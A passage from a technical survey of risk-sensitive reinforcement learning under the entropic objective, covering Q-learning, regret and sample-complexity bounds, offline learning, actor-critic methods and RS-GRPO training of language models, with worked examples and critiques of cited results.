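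The nested objective applies the entropic value at every step, and its one-sample target is r + (γ/β) log exp(β max Q(s′, b′)). The logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the learner ends up with risk-neutral values.

Vivek Borkar's *Q-Learning for Risk-Sensitive Control* (2002) avoids this by learning exponentials. It addresses endless runs without discounting, for which planners solve the eigenvalue equation for the entropic value per step. For a risk-averse learner, each entry W(s, b) moves toward

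exp(βr) × min W(s′, b′) / W(s₀, b₀),

where (s₀, b₀) is a fixed reference pair. The division keeps the table from growing or shrinking without limit, as rescaling does in power iteration. Borkar proved that the table converges with probability 1, and the reference entry converges to the eigenvalue λ. If there is only one state and the risky action is the only choice, the ratio of the two entries is always 1. The learner then simply averages exp(−0.1X), which settles at 0.603 and gives a value of 5.06 per step.

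Discounted problems had no comparable algorithm until 2026, when Thoppe and colleagues proposed two for the nested objective with a > 0. The first keeps two tables, g and Q. At each step it updates the entry of g for the current state and action, and all of Q:

- g ← g + c [exp(−ar/γ − a max Q(s′, b′)) − g]
- Q ← Q + d [−(γ/a) log g − Q]

The step sizes c and d both shrink over time, but d shrinks faster. Q therefore changes slowly enough that g averages many samples before the algorithm takes the logarithm of g.

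The second algorithm keeps only one table, x, which stands for exp(−aQ/γ):

x ← x + c [exp(−ar/γ) × (min x(s′, b′))^γ − x].

This method uses no logarithm, so one sample gives an unbiased target. It also takes less computation, because each step changes a single entry and needs only one sequence of step sizes. Its convergence is harder to prove because the underlying equation is a contraction when errors are measured as ratios, while the algorithm changes x by addition. Thoppe and colleagues compare the table with multiples of the correct solution. If every entry is at most M times its correct value, the average target for each entry is at most M^γ times that entry's correct value. With γ = 0.9, if entries are too large by at most a factor of 10, their average targets are too large by at most a factor of 7.9. The same argument limits underestimates, so the updates push both kinds of error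 toward a ratio of 1.

A multiplicative update, which replaces x with x^(1−c) times the target to the power c, brings back the original bias because it averages the logarithms of the targets, even though it looks more natural for an equation about ratios. For a single play of the risky action, it would converge to a value of 8.

Both convergence proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair. If the learner can draw these pairs independently, the error of the two-table method after n steps shrinks at a rate that can come arbitrarily close to 1/√n. For the one-table method, Thoppe and colleagues prove a rate of about 1/√n only for a simplified version with a single number instead of a table.

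### Regret over repeated episodes

Regret measures how much value an agent loses by using suboptimal policies while it learns. In the episodic setting, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and may change its policy after every episode. Its regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the best entropic value minus the entropic value of the policy it used. In the running example at a = 0.1, each episode in which the agent plans to take the risky action adds 1.94 to the regret, whether or not the action fails. If regret grows like √K, the average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

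The first regret bounds for the entropic objective in an unknown environment date from 2020. As Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, summarize that earlier work, regret was at most about

exp(|β|H²) × (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H) × √(poly(H) K),

where poly(H) is some power of H. They also report a lower bound for every possible algorithm. It lacks the first factor and has H′, a linear function of H, in the second exponent. At |β| = 1 and H = 10, the second factor is about 2,200 and the first is about 10⁴³.

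Fei and colleagues traced the excess to a step in the earlier proof that, for positive β, converts an error in the next step's value into exponential units and back again. Each conversion can multiply the error by exp(βH), so H conversions can multiply it by exp(βH²). Their 2021 proof uses the Bellman equation for exp(βV) from the planning section to stay in exponential units, and takes a logarithm only once, at the end. An error then grows by a factor of only exp(βr) per step, where r is that step's reward, and by at most exp(βH) over the whole episode.

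The algorithm had to change as well. Like many learning algorithms, it is optimistic, which means that it adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. For each step, state and action, it averages exp(β(r + V)) over past visits, where V is the estimated value of the next state. It then adds a bonus proportional to

|exp(β(H − h + 1)) − 1| / √N,

where h is the current step and N is the number of visits. (For a negative β it subtracts the bonus, because a smaller exponential means a higher value.) The 2020 version had H in place of H − h + 1, so its bonus was as large at the last step as at the first. Rewards before step h can multiply an error there by up to exp(β(h − 1)). Multiplying this by the old bonus gives up to about exp(2βH), while the new bonus keeps the product near exp(βH).

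Together, these changes remove the factor exp(|β|H²) from the upper bound. The remaining gap consists of powers of H and the difference between H and H′ in the exponent.

Optimistic exploration fits poorly with risk aversion. The agent keeps trying an uncertain action until it has seen enough harm to rule it out, which may be unacceptable if the harm is real. The agent can instead learn in a simulator or from existing data.

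### How many samples a simulator must provide

A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. The learner therefore has to solve only an estimation problem and does not need to explore. The sample complexity is the number of calls to the simulator needed to get within ε of the optimal values with high probability.

Some gambles require very many samples. For a gamble that pays 10 or −10, the standard error of the entropic value is largest when the bad outcome has probability 1/(1 + exp(20a)). At that probability, the tilted probabilities of the two outcomes are both 0.5, so the rare outcome influences the value as much as the common one.

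| Risk aversion a | Probability of −10 | Mean | Entropic value | Plays for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 7.62 | 4.34 | 14,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 9.64 | 6.63 | 33,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 10.00 | 8.61 | 2.2 million |
| 1 | 0.000000002 | 10.00 | 9.31 | 12 billion |

In the last row, the bad outcome has almost no effect on the mean but lowers the entropic value by 0.69. It happens about once in 485 million plays, so after a million plays a learner almost certainly has the same data as if the gamble were a sure 10. No algorithm can use that data to distinguish the two. For a risk-seeking learner, the same is true of a rare good outcome, such as winning a lottery.

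In a discounted problem with rewards between 0 and 1, returns can differ by up to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the number of samples needed grows with E = exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* proves this for the nested objective, using problems in which each action leads permanently to either a state with reward 1 per step or a state with reward 0. Two versions of such a problem differ slightly in the probability of reaching the state with reward 1. Their optimal values are more than 2ε apart, so no single estimate can be within ε of both, and a learner with too few samples can't tell which version it faces. Each of the A actions in each of the S states is a separate problem of this kind, so the bound is proportional to SA.

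The paper derives its upper bound by analyzing the most direct method, in which the learner calls the simulator equally often for every state and action, uses the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and runs value iteration for the nested objective. In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues improved the analysis of the same algorithm. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and applies when ε is small.

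| Result for learning values | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Upper bound, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization* | SA E² / (ε²β²(1 − γ)²) |
| Upper bound, Bahrami and colleagues | SA E / (ε²β²(1 − γ)²) |
| Lower bound | SA E / (ε²β²) |
| Risk-neutral learning, upper and lower bound | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) |

The upper and lower bounds for learning accurate values now differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. For learning a good policy, the lower bound is the same, but the upper bound has an additional factor equal to the smaller of S and 1/(1 − γ)².

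Bahrami and colleagues improve the bound by using an inequality that takes variance into account. A risk-averse learner estimates the average of exp(−aV), which lies between m = 1/E and 1. The learner then takes the logarithm of this average, so the relative error matters. The first analysis allows for the same absolute error whatever the average is, so it requires about 1/m² samples when the average is close to m. But the average can be close to m only if exp(−aV) is almost always close to m, and then its variance is small. Taking this into account reduces the requirement to about 1/m samples. The new constant is 16 times as large as the old one, so the new bound is better only when E exceeds 16.

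Bahrami and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Essakine and Vernade for undiscounted tasks of H steps, in which the learner collects data by acting. The number of samples grows like exp(|β|H), the same rate with H in place of the effective horizon. The proof doesn't carry over to discounted problems, where the expectation in the exponential equation is raised to the power γ.

The lower bound also constrains the convergence rate of Q-learning, because it covers every algorithm that learns from independent samples, including the two-table method of Thoppe and colleagues. If the error shrinks at nearly 1/√n, its constant factor must therefore grow at least like the square root of E in the worst case.

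These numbers quickly become impractical. Rewards with a range of 20 at a = 0.1 are equivalent to rewards between 0 and 1 at a = 2, so with γ = 0.9 the running example has an E of exp(20), or about 485 million. Halving a would reduce this to about 22,000. The bounds have to cover the hardest problem, but many problems are easier. If the states that can follow an action differ in value by at most D, only exp(aD) matters for estimating that action's value.

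In an experiment in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization*, an agent moves left or right along eight states, with a small reward at one end, a large one at the other, and γ = 0.95. The learner needed noticeably more samples at a = 1 than in the risk-neutral case, and many more still at a = 1.25. The largest datasets had only 1,600 samples, whereas the bound of Bahrami and colleagues would require more than a trillion at a = 1 for 95% confidence, even with ε = 20, the full range of possible returns. The experiment confirms that more risk aversion requires more data, but it can't show whether the growth is exponential.

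### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the learner has a fixed dataset and can't gather more data. The dataset may contain few examples of the best actions, so the guarantees depend on coverage. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, from November 2026, measures coverage by a number C. For each state and action, it divides how often the optimal policy would use that pair, capped at 1/S, where S is the number of states, by how often the pair appears in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If the optimal policy and the data both visit all states equally often, but the data include the optimal action only one time in twenty, C is 20.

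The algorithm estimates transition probabilities from the data and penalizes the value of each action, with larger penalties for actions that have fewer records. An online agent can be optimistic because it will discover its mistakes, but an offline learner never tests its estimates, so it has to be pessimistic where data are missing or sparse. This pessimism is separate from risk aversion and applies to risk-seeking learners too. It also protects against bad outcomes that never appear in the data.

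With a small ε, the algorithm needs at most about

SC(E + 1/E − 2) / (d ε²β²(1 − γ)²)

records, where d is the share of time, discounted, that the optimal policy spends in its least-visited state. The lower bound has the same exponential term, with 1 − γ in place of d(1 − γ)². An earlier method, robust fitted-Z iteration, had a guarantee only for risk-averse learners. Its bound grows like E² and requires data that cover what any policy might do, instead of only the optimal one.

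The remaining gap, 1/(d(1 − γ)), can be large. If the optimal policy never visits some state, d is zero and the upper bound is uninformative, even though that state may be irrelevant. The penalty is also very conservative. At |β| = 1 and γ = 0.9, it stays at its maximum, and the algorithm treats the action as worthless, until a state-action pair has several hundred thousand records.

The same paper improves the lower bound for simulators. The original bound contains E − 3, so it gives no information when |β| is below about 1.1(1 − γ). Choosing different probabilities in the proof replaces E − 3 with E + 1/E − 2. The new bound is informative for every β and has the same exponential term as the upper bound of Bahrami and colleagues.

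### Other certainty equivalents

The exponential factor comes from the exponential utility, not from risk aversion in general. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) give an upper bound for nested objectives that use any optimized certainty equivalent. The bound is proportional to the square of u(−1/(1 − γ)), the utility of the largest possible loss. At γ = 0.9, this utility is −100 for CVaR with α = 0.1 and about −22,000 for the entropic risk with a = 1. For policy learning, the CVaR bound is SA/(ε²α²(1 − γ)⁶), which has no exponential factor. The general bound is looser than the specialized ones, and for the entropic risk it still grows like E².

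Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study fixed datasets of K runs with H steps each. They cover both nested and static objectives, adding a running budget to the state for the static ones. For both, the loss compared with the best policy shrinks like √(CS/K) times a factor that depends on the steepness or range of the utility, where C is again a measure of coverage. The steepness over the possible range is at most 1/α for CVaR and exp(aH) for the entropic risk.

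Wang and colleagues' lower bound is less informative about risk-averse entropic learning. They obtain an exponential factor from it by using the convex utility of a risk-seeking agent, although their definition allows only concave utilities. With a risk-averse exponential utility, the same factor is at most 4/(3a), because the rare outcome in their construction is the good one.

Mortensen and Talebi prove that when the utility of some losses is minus infinity, no number of samples is enough to learn in every such problem, except with utilities that reduce to the plain mean. The worst-case objective, the limit of the entropic value as a goes to infinity, is an example. A gamble that pays 10 except for a one-in-a-billion chance of −10 has a worst case of −10, while a sure 10 has a worst case of 10. However many samples the learner collects, the bad outcome could be so rare that it probably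 would not appear in them.

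## Policy gradients and deep reinforcement learning

A Q-table needs an entry for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Policy gradient methods train the policy itself, a network with parameters θ that gives the probability π(b | s) of each action b in state s. They run the policy, observe the returns, and change θ so that actions from runs with high returns become more likely.

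### The gradient and the advantage

For a single run, let

g = Σ ∇ log π(bₜ | sₜ),

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ and the sum covers the steps of the run. g is the direction in which θ must move to make the run more likely. Transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out and the learner needs no model of the environment. The gradient of the average return is E[R g], where R is the return of the run.

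The average of g is zero because the probabilities of all runs always add up to 1. Subtracting a constant from R therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can make estimates of the gradient much less noisy. The constant is usually close to the average return, and using the average itself gives E[(R − E[R]) g]. The factor R − E[R] is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a run went than average.

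Differentiating the entropic value (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] in the same way gives

(1/β) E[exp(βR) g] / E[exp(βR)].

Subtracting the constant 1/β from the weight on g gives the entropic advantage:

A = (1/β)(exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)] − 1).

For either sign of β, A is positive exactly when the return exceeds the entropic value. As β goes to zero, A approaches R − E[R].

Suppose a policy takes the safe and the risky action equally often, and a batch of twenty runs contains ten returns of 7, nine of 10 and one of −10.

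| Objective | Weight of each 7 | Weight of each 10 | Weight of the −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.1 | −1.04 | 2.09 | −8.4 |
| Mean | −0.50 | 2.50 | −17.5 |
| Risk-averse, a = 0.1 | 0.97 | 3.31 | −39.4 |
| Risk-averse, a = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −19.0 |

For the mean, the nine successes add up to 22.5, which outweighs the failure, so the update favors the risky action. At a = 0.1, they add up to 29.8, which is less than the failure's 39.4, so the update favors the safe action.

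At a = 1, the failure accounts for nearly all of the sum of exponentials. The other nineteen runs all get a weight of 1.00, so a 7 counts the same as a 10. In a batch of n runs, no weight can exceed 1/a or fall below −(n − 1)/a, so a very risk-averse learner learns little from its successes. If the ten risky plays include no failure, the update favors the risky action at every a. Dividing by a batch average also brings back the small-sample bias.

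### Early methods

Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, derived this gradient for robot movements, but without subtracting 1/β. They showed that near a = 0 the expected gradient is that of the mean with the average return subtracted, and concluded that its estimates are automatically less noisy. But the average return is subtracted only in expectation, and in a finite sample every weight still contains the constant −1/a, which is −100 at a = 0.01. The paper does mention that one can subtract a further constant.

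They also found that the objective counts the policy's own randomness as risk, which is a more basic problem. A learner has to try different actions to find good ones, and this makes its returns vary. In a one-dimensional example, risk-averse updates always reduced exploration, which can end the search too early, while risk-seeking updates sometimes increased it.

In a simulated portfolio of 30 assets, raising a from 0.1 to 10 produced lower but steadier returns, as intended. The method was less successful in robot badminton. In simulation, policies trained with a = 1 or 2 reached a higher average reward than the risk-neutral policy, but the more cautious policies hit the shuttlecock harder, contrary to a simplified model's prediction. Nass and colleagues failed to train strokes with different levels of risk, and blamed the hardware and the mixing of exploration with risk.

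In 2021 Erfaun Noorani and John Baras applied the exponential criterion to REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. Their version weights the action at step t by (1/β) exp(βRₜ), where Rₜ is the discounted return from that step on. Noorani and colleagues later analyzed and tested it. The weight omits rewards received before step t. When the objective is the expected return, this doesn't change the expected gradient, because those rewards only add a term that averages zero. Under the exponential criterion, the exponential of the earlier rewards multiplies that of the later ones, so omitting them changes the gradient.

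Their test problems included Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum. Plain REINFORCE failed to learn the task, while the exponential version, with either sign of β, did about as well as REINFORCE with a baseline. They also built an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values, so the actor can learn before the full return is known. On Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the risk-neutral version needed 5,000 episodes to match what the exponential version achieved in 2,000.

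### The exponential actor-critic

The critic in that method stores exponentials of values, which easily become too large or too small for a network to learn. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) tested this kind of critic on Cart-Pole at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and it learned an optimal policy at only one of them. Its values and gradients almost vanished for negative β and exploded for positive β.

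Their alternative, rsEAC, starts from two gradient theorems. For a policy that randomizes, the gradient weights each action by exp(β(Q − V))/β, where Q is the entropic value of the action and V that of the state. For a deterministic policy μ(s), the weight is simpler:

∇μ(s) ∇_b Q(s, b), evaluated at b = μ(s).

The actor shifts its action in the direction that raises Q, and this update contains no exponential of a value. Both theorems average over the states the agent would visit under tilted probabilities, so a cautious agent gives more weight to states that precede bad outcomes.

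rsEAC learns from a stored collection of past transitions and doesn't know the tilted probabilities, so it averages over the stored states instead. Granados and Pacheco prove that small steps in this direction still improve the policy if each state has its own parameters. A neural network shares its parameters among states, so an improvement in common states can make a rare, dangerous one worse.

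The critic network outputs x, an estimate of βQ, and training reduces (exp(x) − exp(y))². The target is y = βr + γx′, where x′ is the output for the next state and action. Since γ is 0.99 and β stays fixed, the critic learns a form of the nested objective, although the theorems concern undiscounted returns. The gradient contains the factor

exp(x)(exp(x) − exp(y)) = exp(m) f, with m = x + max(x, y).

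Here f always lies between −1 and 1, so only exp(m) can cause problems. For a negative β, the algorithm subtracts the smallest m in the batch from every m and caps the result at 5. For a positive β, it subtracts the largest m and raises any result below −5 to −5. One transition's factor can then be at most exp(5), or about 148, times another's. With these changes, the critic supported optimal policies on Cart-Pole at all four settings.

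Normalization rescales a whole batch, but the cap changes the values the critic learns. Suppose the critic learns one value for a safe action and one for a risky action, from large batches that contain both. At a = 0.1, no transition reaches the cap, and the risky action's estimate settles at the correct value of 5.06. At a = 1, the cap limits the influence of the bad outcome, and the estimate settles near 5.6, while the true value is −7.70. The agent still chooses the safe action, but its effective risk aversion is far below the specified a.

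In the main tests, robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator earn reward for speed in either direction. Granados and Pacheco add zero-mean noise to the reward in one region of each track. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the Swimmer and HalfCheetah robots and 7 for Ant. They compare rsEAC with two methods that penalize variability, mean-variance policy iteration and mean Gini deviation, and with the actor-critic of Noorani and colleagues. Each method trains for a million steps on each of ten random seeds.

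rsEAC learned to stay out of the noisy regions with returns comparable to those of the other methods. It beat the older exponential method on every task, matched mean-variance policy iteration on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and did better on Ant. In a simpler pendulum task with noise of standard deviation 1, it avoided the noisy region at β = −1 and sought it out at β = 1, and balanced the pole well in both cases.

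These results show that the stabilized training works with neural networks, but they are a weaker test of the exponential objective because the noise is normally distributed. The penalty for each step in a region with standard deviation 10 is therefore exactly 50a, or 2.5 at a = 0.05, and a mean-variance objective would impose the same penalty. A robot that can run equally fast the other way also loses nothing by avoiding the noise. Rare, large losses would be a harder test. The comparison with the older exponential method is also slightly uneven, since Granados and Pacheco tried a from 0.0025 to 0.05 for rsEAC but from 0.01 to 1 for the older method. They acknowledge that exponentials may still cause instability in some settings and that β needs tuning for each task.

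### The relaxed actor-critic

In November 2026, Jonnalagadda and colleagues proposed a critic that avoids exponentials altogether. It stores W = βU, where U is the nested value, so the exact equation for a fixed policy is

W(s) = βr + γ log E[exp(W(s′))].

By the KL duality, any distribution q over next states gives a lower bound on the logarithm:

log E[exp(W(s′))] ≥ E_q[W(s′)] − KL(q, p),

where p is the true distribution. The learner doesn't know p, so the method replaces −KL(q, p) with log q(s′ | s) for the next state that actually occurred, and trains q to make the observed transitions likely.

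The bound is exact only if q is the tilted distribution, but this training moves q toward p. Jonnalagadda and colleagues admit the mismatch and work out its effect. Once q equals p, the target is

βr − γH + γE[W(s′)],

where H is the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable it is. This is the ordinary risk-neutral target with an extra entropy term. They show that the error disappears only if transitions are deterministic, and can otherwise reach γ/(1 − γ) times the largest combined gap in any state. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 99.

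They describe the entropy term as a penalty on unpredictable states for either sign of β. That is correct for W, but the actor compares policies by W/β. With β = −a, the division turns the target into

r + (γ/a)H + γE[U(s′)],

so a risk-averse agent receives a bonus for unpredictability. Suppose the risky action leads to a state worth 10 or −10, and ignore discounting. H is 0.325, so at a = 0.1 the action's value is 8 + 3.25 = 11.25 instead of 5.06, and the cautious agent prefers it to a sure 7. At β = 0.1 its value is 4.75, and the risk-seeking agent plays it safe. With an accurate transition model, the method therefore reverses the intended preferences, and the bonus grows as a shrinks.

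To choose β, Jonnalagadda and colleagues first train a risk-neutral policy and measure the mean and variance of its returns. They then set

β = ρ |mean| / variance,

where ρ is a preference between −1 and 1, and check whether the third and fourth cumulants are small compared with the variance term. The rule adapts to the units of the reward, which is useful. For the risky action, ρ = −1 gives a = 0.22. The variance term then lowers the value by 4 and the third cumulant by a further 4.7, so the check correctly warns that a is too large for the mean-variance approximation. A weakness is that adding 10 to every reward raises the suggested a to 0.5, although such a change makes no difference to an entropic decision maker.

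The results are mixed. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent with β = −0.01 kept an adult patient's blood glucose stable, while a risk-neutral method drove it to fatally low levels. In a power-grid task, the total reward was −182 at β = −0.01, −170 at β = 0 and −242 at β = 0.01. The cautious agent (β = −0.01) had the steadiest rewards, with a standard deviation of 1.00 per step, compared with 1.12 and 1.33 for the other two. Because of the entropy term, it is unclear how much of this behavior comes from the entropic objective.

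### CVaR gradients and learned distributions

A CVaR policy gradient uses only the worst fraction α of runs. If q is the α-quantile of the returns, a run with a return R below q has weight (R − q)/α, and all others have weight zero. In the batch of twenty runs at α = 0.2, q is 7, so the failed run has weight −85 and the other nineteen have weight zero. If the batch contains no failure, every CVaR weight is zero, while the entropic gradient, which uses every run, points toward the risky action.

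Distributional reinforcement learning instead applies a risk measure to a learned distribution of returns, as Cherrat and colleagues did for hedging. Training doesn't require exponentials, but a planning result from Marthe and colleagues limits which risk measures an agent can reliably use this way at every step. The learned distribution can also miss rare events. Suppose the critic stores 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at 1.6%, and the risky action fails 1% of the time. Every stored value is then 10, so the computed entropic value is 10 for every a, while the true value at a = 1 is −5.39.

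Jonnalagadda and colleagues compare these approaches directly. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and shorter routes pass closer to the edge.

| Method | Steps to the goal, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Relaxed actor-critic, β = −0.01 | 17.0 ± 1.6 |
| Relaxed actor-critic, β = 0.01 | 15.0 ± 0.0 |
| Entropic Q-learning, β = −0.01 | 20.5 ± 3.8 |
| Entropic Q-learning, β = 0.01 | 15.5 ± 1.1 |
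| CVaR policy gradient | 14.5 ± 1.0 |
| Distributional methods with CVaR | 14.2 ± 1.6 and 16.7 ± 6.6 |

The cautious relaxed agent kept away from the cliff, while the CVaR agents had no consistent safety margin. Oddly, the risk-seeking agent was the most predictable. The entropy term could explain this. The transition model isn't conditioned on the action, so the policy's own randomness counts as entropy, which a positive β penalizes and a negative β rewards. But entropic Q-learning shows a similar pattern without such a term, so the entropy term can't be the whole explanation.

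They also trained agents to invest in large American companies on data from 2013 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2021 to 2023. DSAC is a distributional actor-critic method. Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak and can exceed 100% because the agents could borrow.

| Method | Total return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, β = −0.1 | +46% | 25% |
| Relaxed, β = −0.05 | +24% | 13% |
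| Relaxed, β = −0.01 | +22% | 23% |
| Relaxed, β = 0 | −90% | 130% |
| Relaxed, β = 0.1 | −50% | 182% |
| DSAC with CVaR | +47% | 19% |

All the risk-averse agents made money, while the others borrowed heavily and lost at least half of theirs. An investor using the 2020 results would have chosen β = −0.01 among the relaxed agents, and the CVaR version of DSAC. The CVaR version did better on both measures. Jonnalagadda and colleagues argue that their method's advantage is smooth control through β, but the most risk-averse of the relaxed agents had the highest return, and drawdown did not fall steadily with a.

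The paper also reports a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of −0.86 for the agent that gained 46%. With a risk-free rate of zero, as here, returns that compound to a gain must have a positive Sharpe ratio, so the two figures can't come from the same returns.

The comparison also handicaps the distributional methods. All critics are linear, all actors have a single layer, and methods designed to reuse old data must learn from new data only. This isolates the effect of the objective, but gives little evidence of how the methods compare without these restrictions.

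### When the environment changes

Most of the evidence on changed dynamics comes from Noorani and colleagues, who tested agents with poles of different lengths. They measured both the average return and the mean of the worst tenth of returns. On Cart-Pole, the mean of the worst tenth stayed high over a wider range of lengths for risk-averse agents than for risk-neutral ones. On Acrobot, they changed the link length from 1.0 to values between 0.7 and 1.3, and the risk-averse actor-critic was more robust only to small changes.

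Risk aversion may not explain the robustness. Risk-seeking agents were also somewhat more robust than risk-neutral ones, which risk aversion would not predict. Some actor-critic agents were almost risk-neutral, because they used a = 0.001 and discounted returns on Cart-Pole lie between 0 and 100. At that setting, a coin toss between 0 and 100 has a mean of 50 and an entropic value of 48.75. The exponential also changes the size and noise of the updates, which alone could lead to a different policy.

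The portfolio test covers a real change, the 2022 rise in interest rates, but it is a single episode, and an agent that avoids borrowing would have survived it for many reasons. Granados and Pacheco test their agents only in their training environments. None of these studies trains entropic, CVaR and distributional agents on the same robot and then changes its mass or friction. They also don't compare risk aversion with varying those properties during training, a common way to prepare a robot for conditions its simulator gets wrong.

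## Training language models with the exponential objective

A language model is a policy too. The prompt is the starting state, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. If a program can check the finished answer, as in mathematics or coding, the model usually gets one reward at the end. There is no discounting, so the static and nested objectives are the same.

Researchers have used a positive β to help a model find a better solution among many attempts, and a negative β to keep an agent from causing rare accidents.

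### Groups of sampled answers

Most of this work modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, typically 16 to 64. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, so GRPO needs no critic. The original method also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

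In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace this advantage with the entropic advantage from the previous section. They estimate the expectation of exp(βr) by its average over the group and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. They call the method RS-GRPO.

They aim to raise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@32 of 81%. Pass@k matters when a checker can pick out the correct answer. Ordinary training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k by making the answers more alike. In one of their tests, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 9.9% to 11.8% but lowered its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

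### Right-or-wrong rewards

When the only rewards are 0 and 1, the entropic objective does less than its name suggests. If a share p of the group's answers is correct, the entropic advantage of every answer is its ordinary advantage, r − p, times

c(p) = (exp(β) − 1) / (β(1 − p + p exp(β))).

Yu, Zuo and colleagues prove this identity in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026). The factor is the same for every answer in the group and always positive, so it never reverses the direction of an update.

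| Share of answers correct | c at β = −2 | c at β = 2 | c at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 0.46 | 2.28 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 15 in 16 | 2.28 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

A positive β gives more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones. At β = 2 the total size of the advantages is largest for prompts that the model solves 27% of the time, compared with 50% at β = 0. A larger β does not always give a hard prompt more weight, as the top row shows.

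Dong and colleagues point out the consequence for the objective itself. If the model solves a prompt with probability q, the prompt's entropic value is

(1/β) log(1 − q + q exp(β)),

which rises with q for every β. On a single prompt, the policy with the highest entropic value is therefore the one with the highest average reward. There is no gamble to accept or refuse, and β only shifts effort between prompts.

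That shift can still help pass@k. For a positive β, the objective is risk-seeking about answers, but it favors even success rates across prompts because the value above is a concave function of q. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At β = 2, the first model has an average entropic value of 0.72 and a pass@32 of nearly 100%, while the second has an average value of 0.50 and a pass@32 of 50%.

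### Escaping a familiar answer

Jiang and colleagues give a different argument for a positive β, based on how training progresses. A pretrained language model starts out strongly favoring certain behaviors, and ordinary training may reinforce a decent behavior instead of finding a better one.

They illustrate this with a choice among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action has a reward of 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated around another peak, where the reward is 0.6. Training settled at 0.6 when β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more. Since the rewards are fixed, the best policy is the same for every β, and the only randomness is in the policy's choices. Nass and colleagues treated that randomness as a nuisance in robot training, but here it allows the policy to escape the lower peak.

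A smaller example shows the mechanism. Let the best action pay 1 and have probability 0.01, a familiar action pay 0.6 and have probability 0.9, and a bad action pay nothing and have probability 0.09. The average reward is 0.55, so the familiar action has a small positive advantage. In a softmax policy (one whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of adjustable scores), each score moves by the action's advantage times its probability. The familiar action is 90 times as common as the best one, so its score rises more. After one step with learning rate 1, the best action's probability changes as follows:

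| β | Probability of the best action after one step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97% |
| 4 | 1.00% |
| 8 | 1.04% |
| 16 | 1.10% |
| 32 | 1.06% |

Jiang and colleagues prove each part of this pattern. Whenever some action is neither best nor worst, there are starting policies from which the ordinary gradient makes the best action less likely. A β of at least log(1/π)/Δ always makes it more likely, where π is the best action's probability and Δ is its lead over the second-best reward. This threshold is 11.5 in the example. Beyond some point, though, raising β makes the improvement smaller, because the advantages contain the factor 1/β.

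These lemmas use exact averages over all actions, but a language model learns only from the answers it samples. An answer with probability 0.01 has a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 samples. If it doesn't appear, training can't reward it, whatever the value of β.

### Results on mathematics and programming

Jiang and colleagues trained five models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks, mostly from competitions. The table gives the average pass@1 and pass@32 for three of the models.

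| Model | Untrained | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points in these runs without a real loss in pass@1. Methods built for pass@k did as well or better on pass@32. One of them reached 51.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its pass@1 was 26.2%, below RS-GRPO's 28.6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to easy prompts, where several pass@k methods stop learning once the model succeeds often enough, while the entropic advantage vanishes only when all answers get the same reward.

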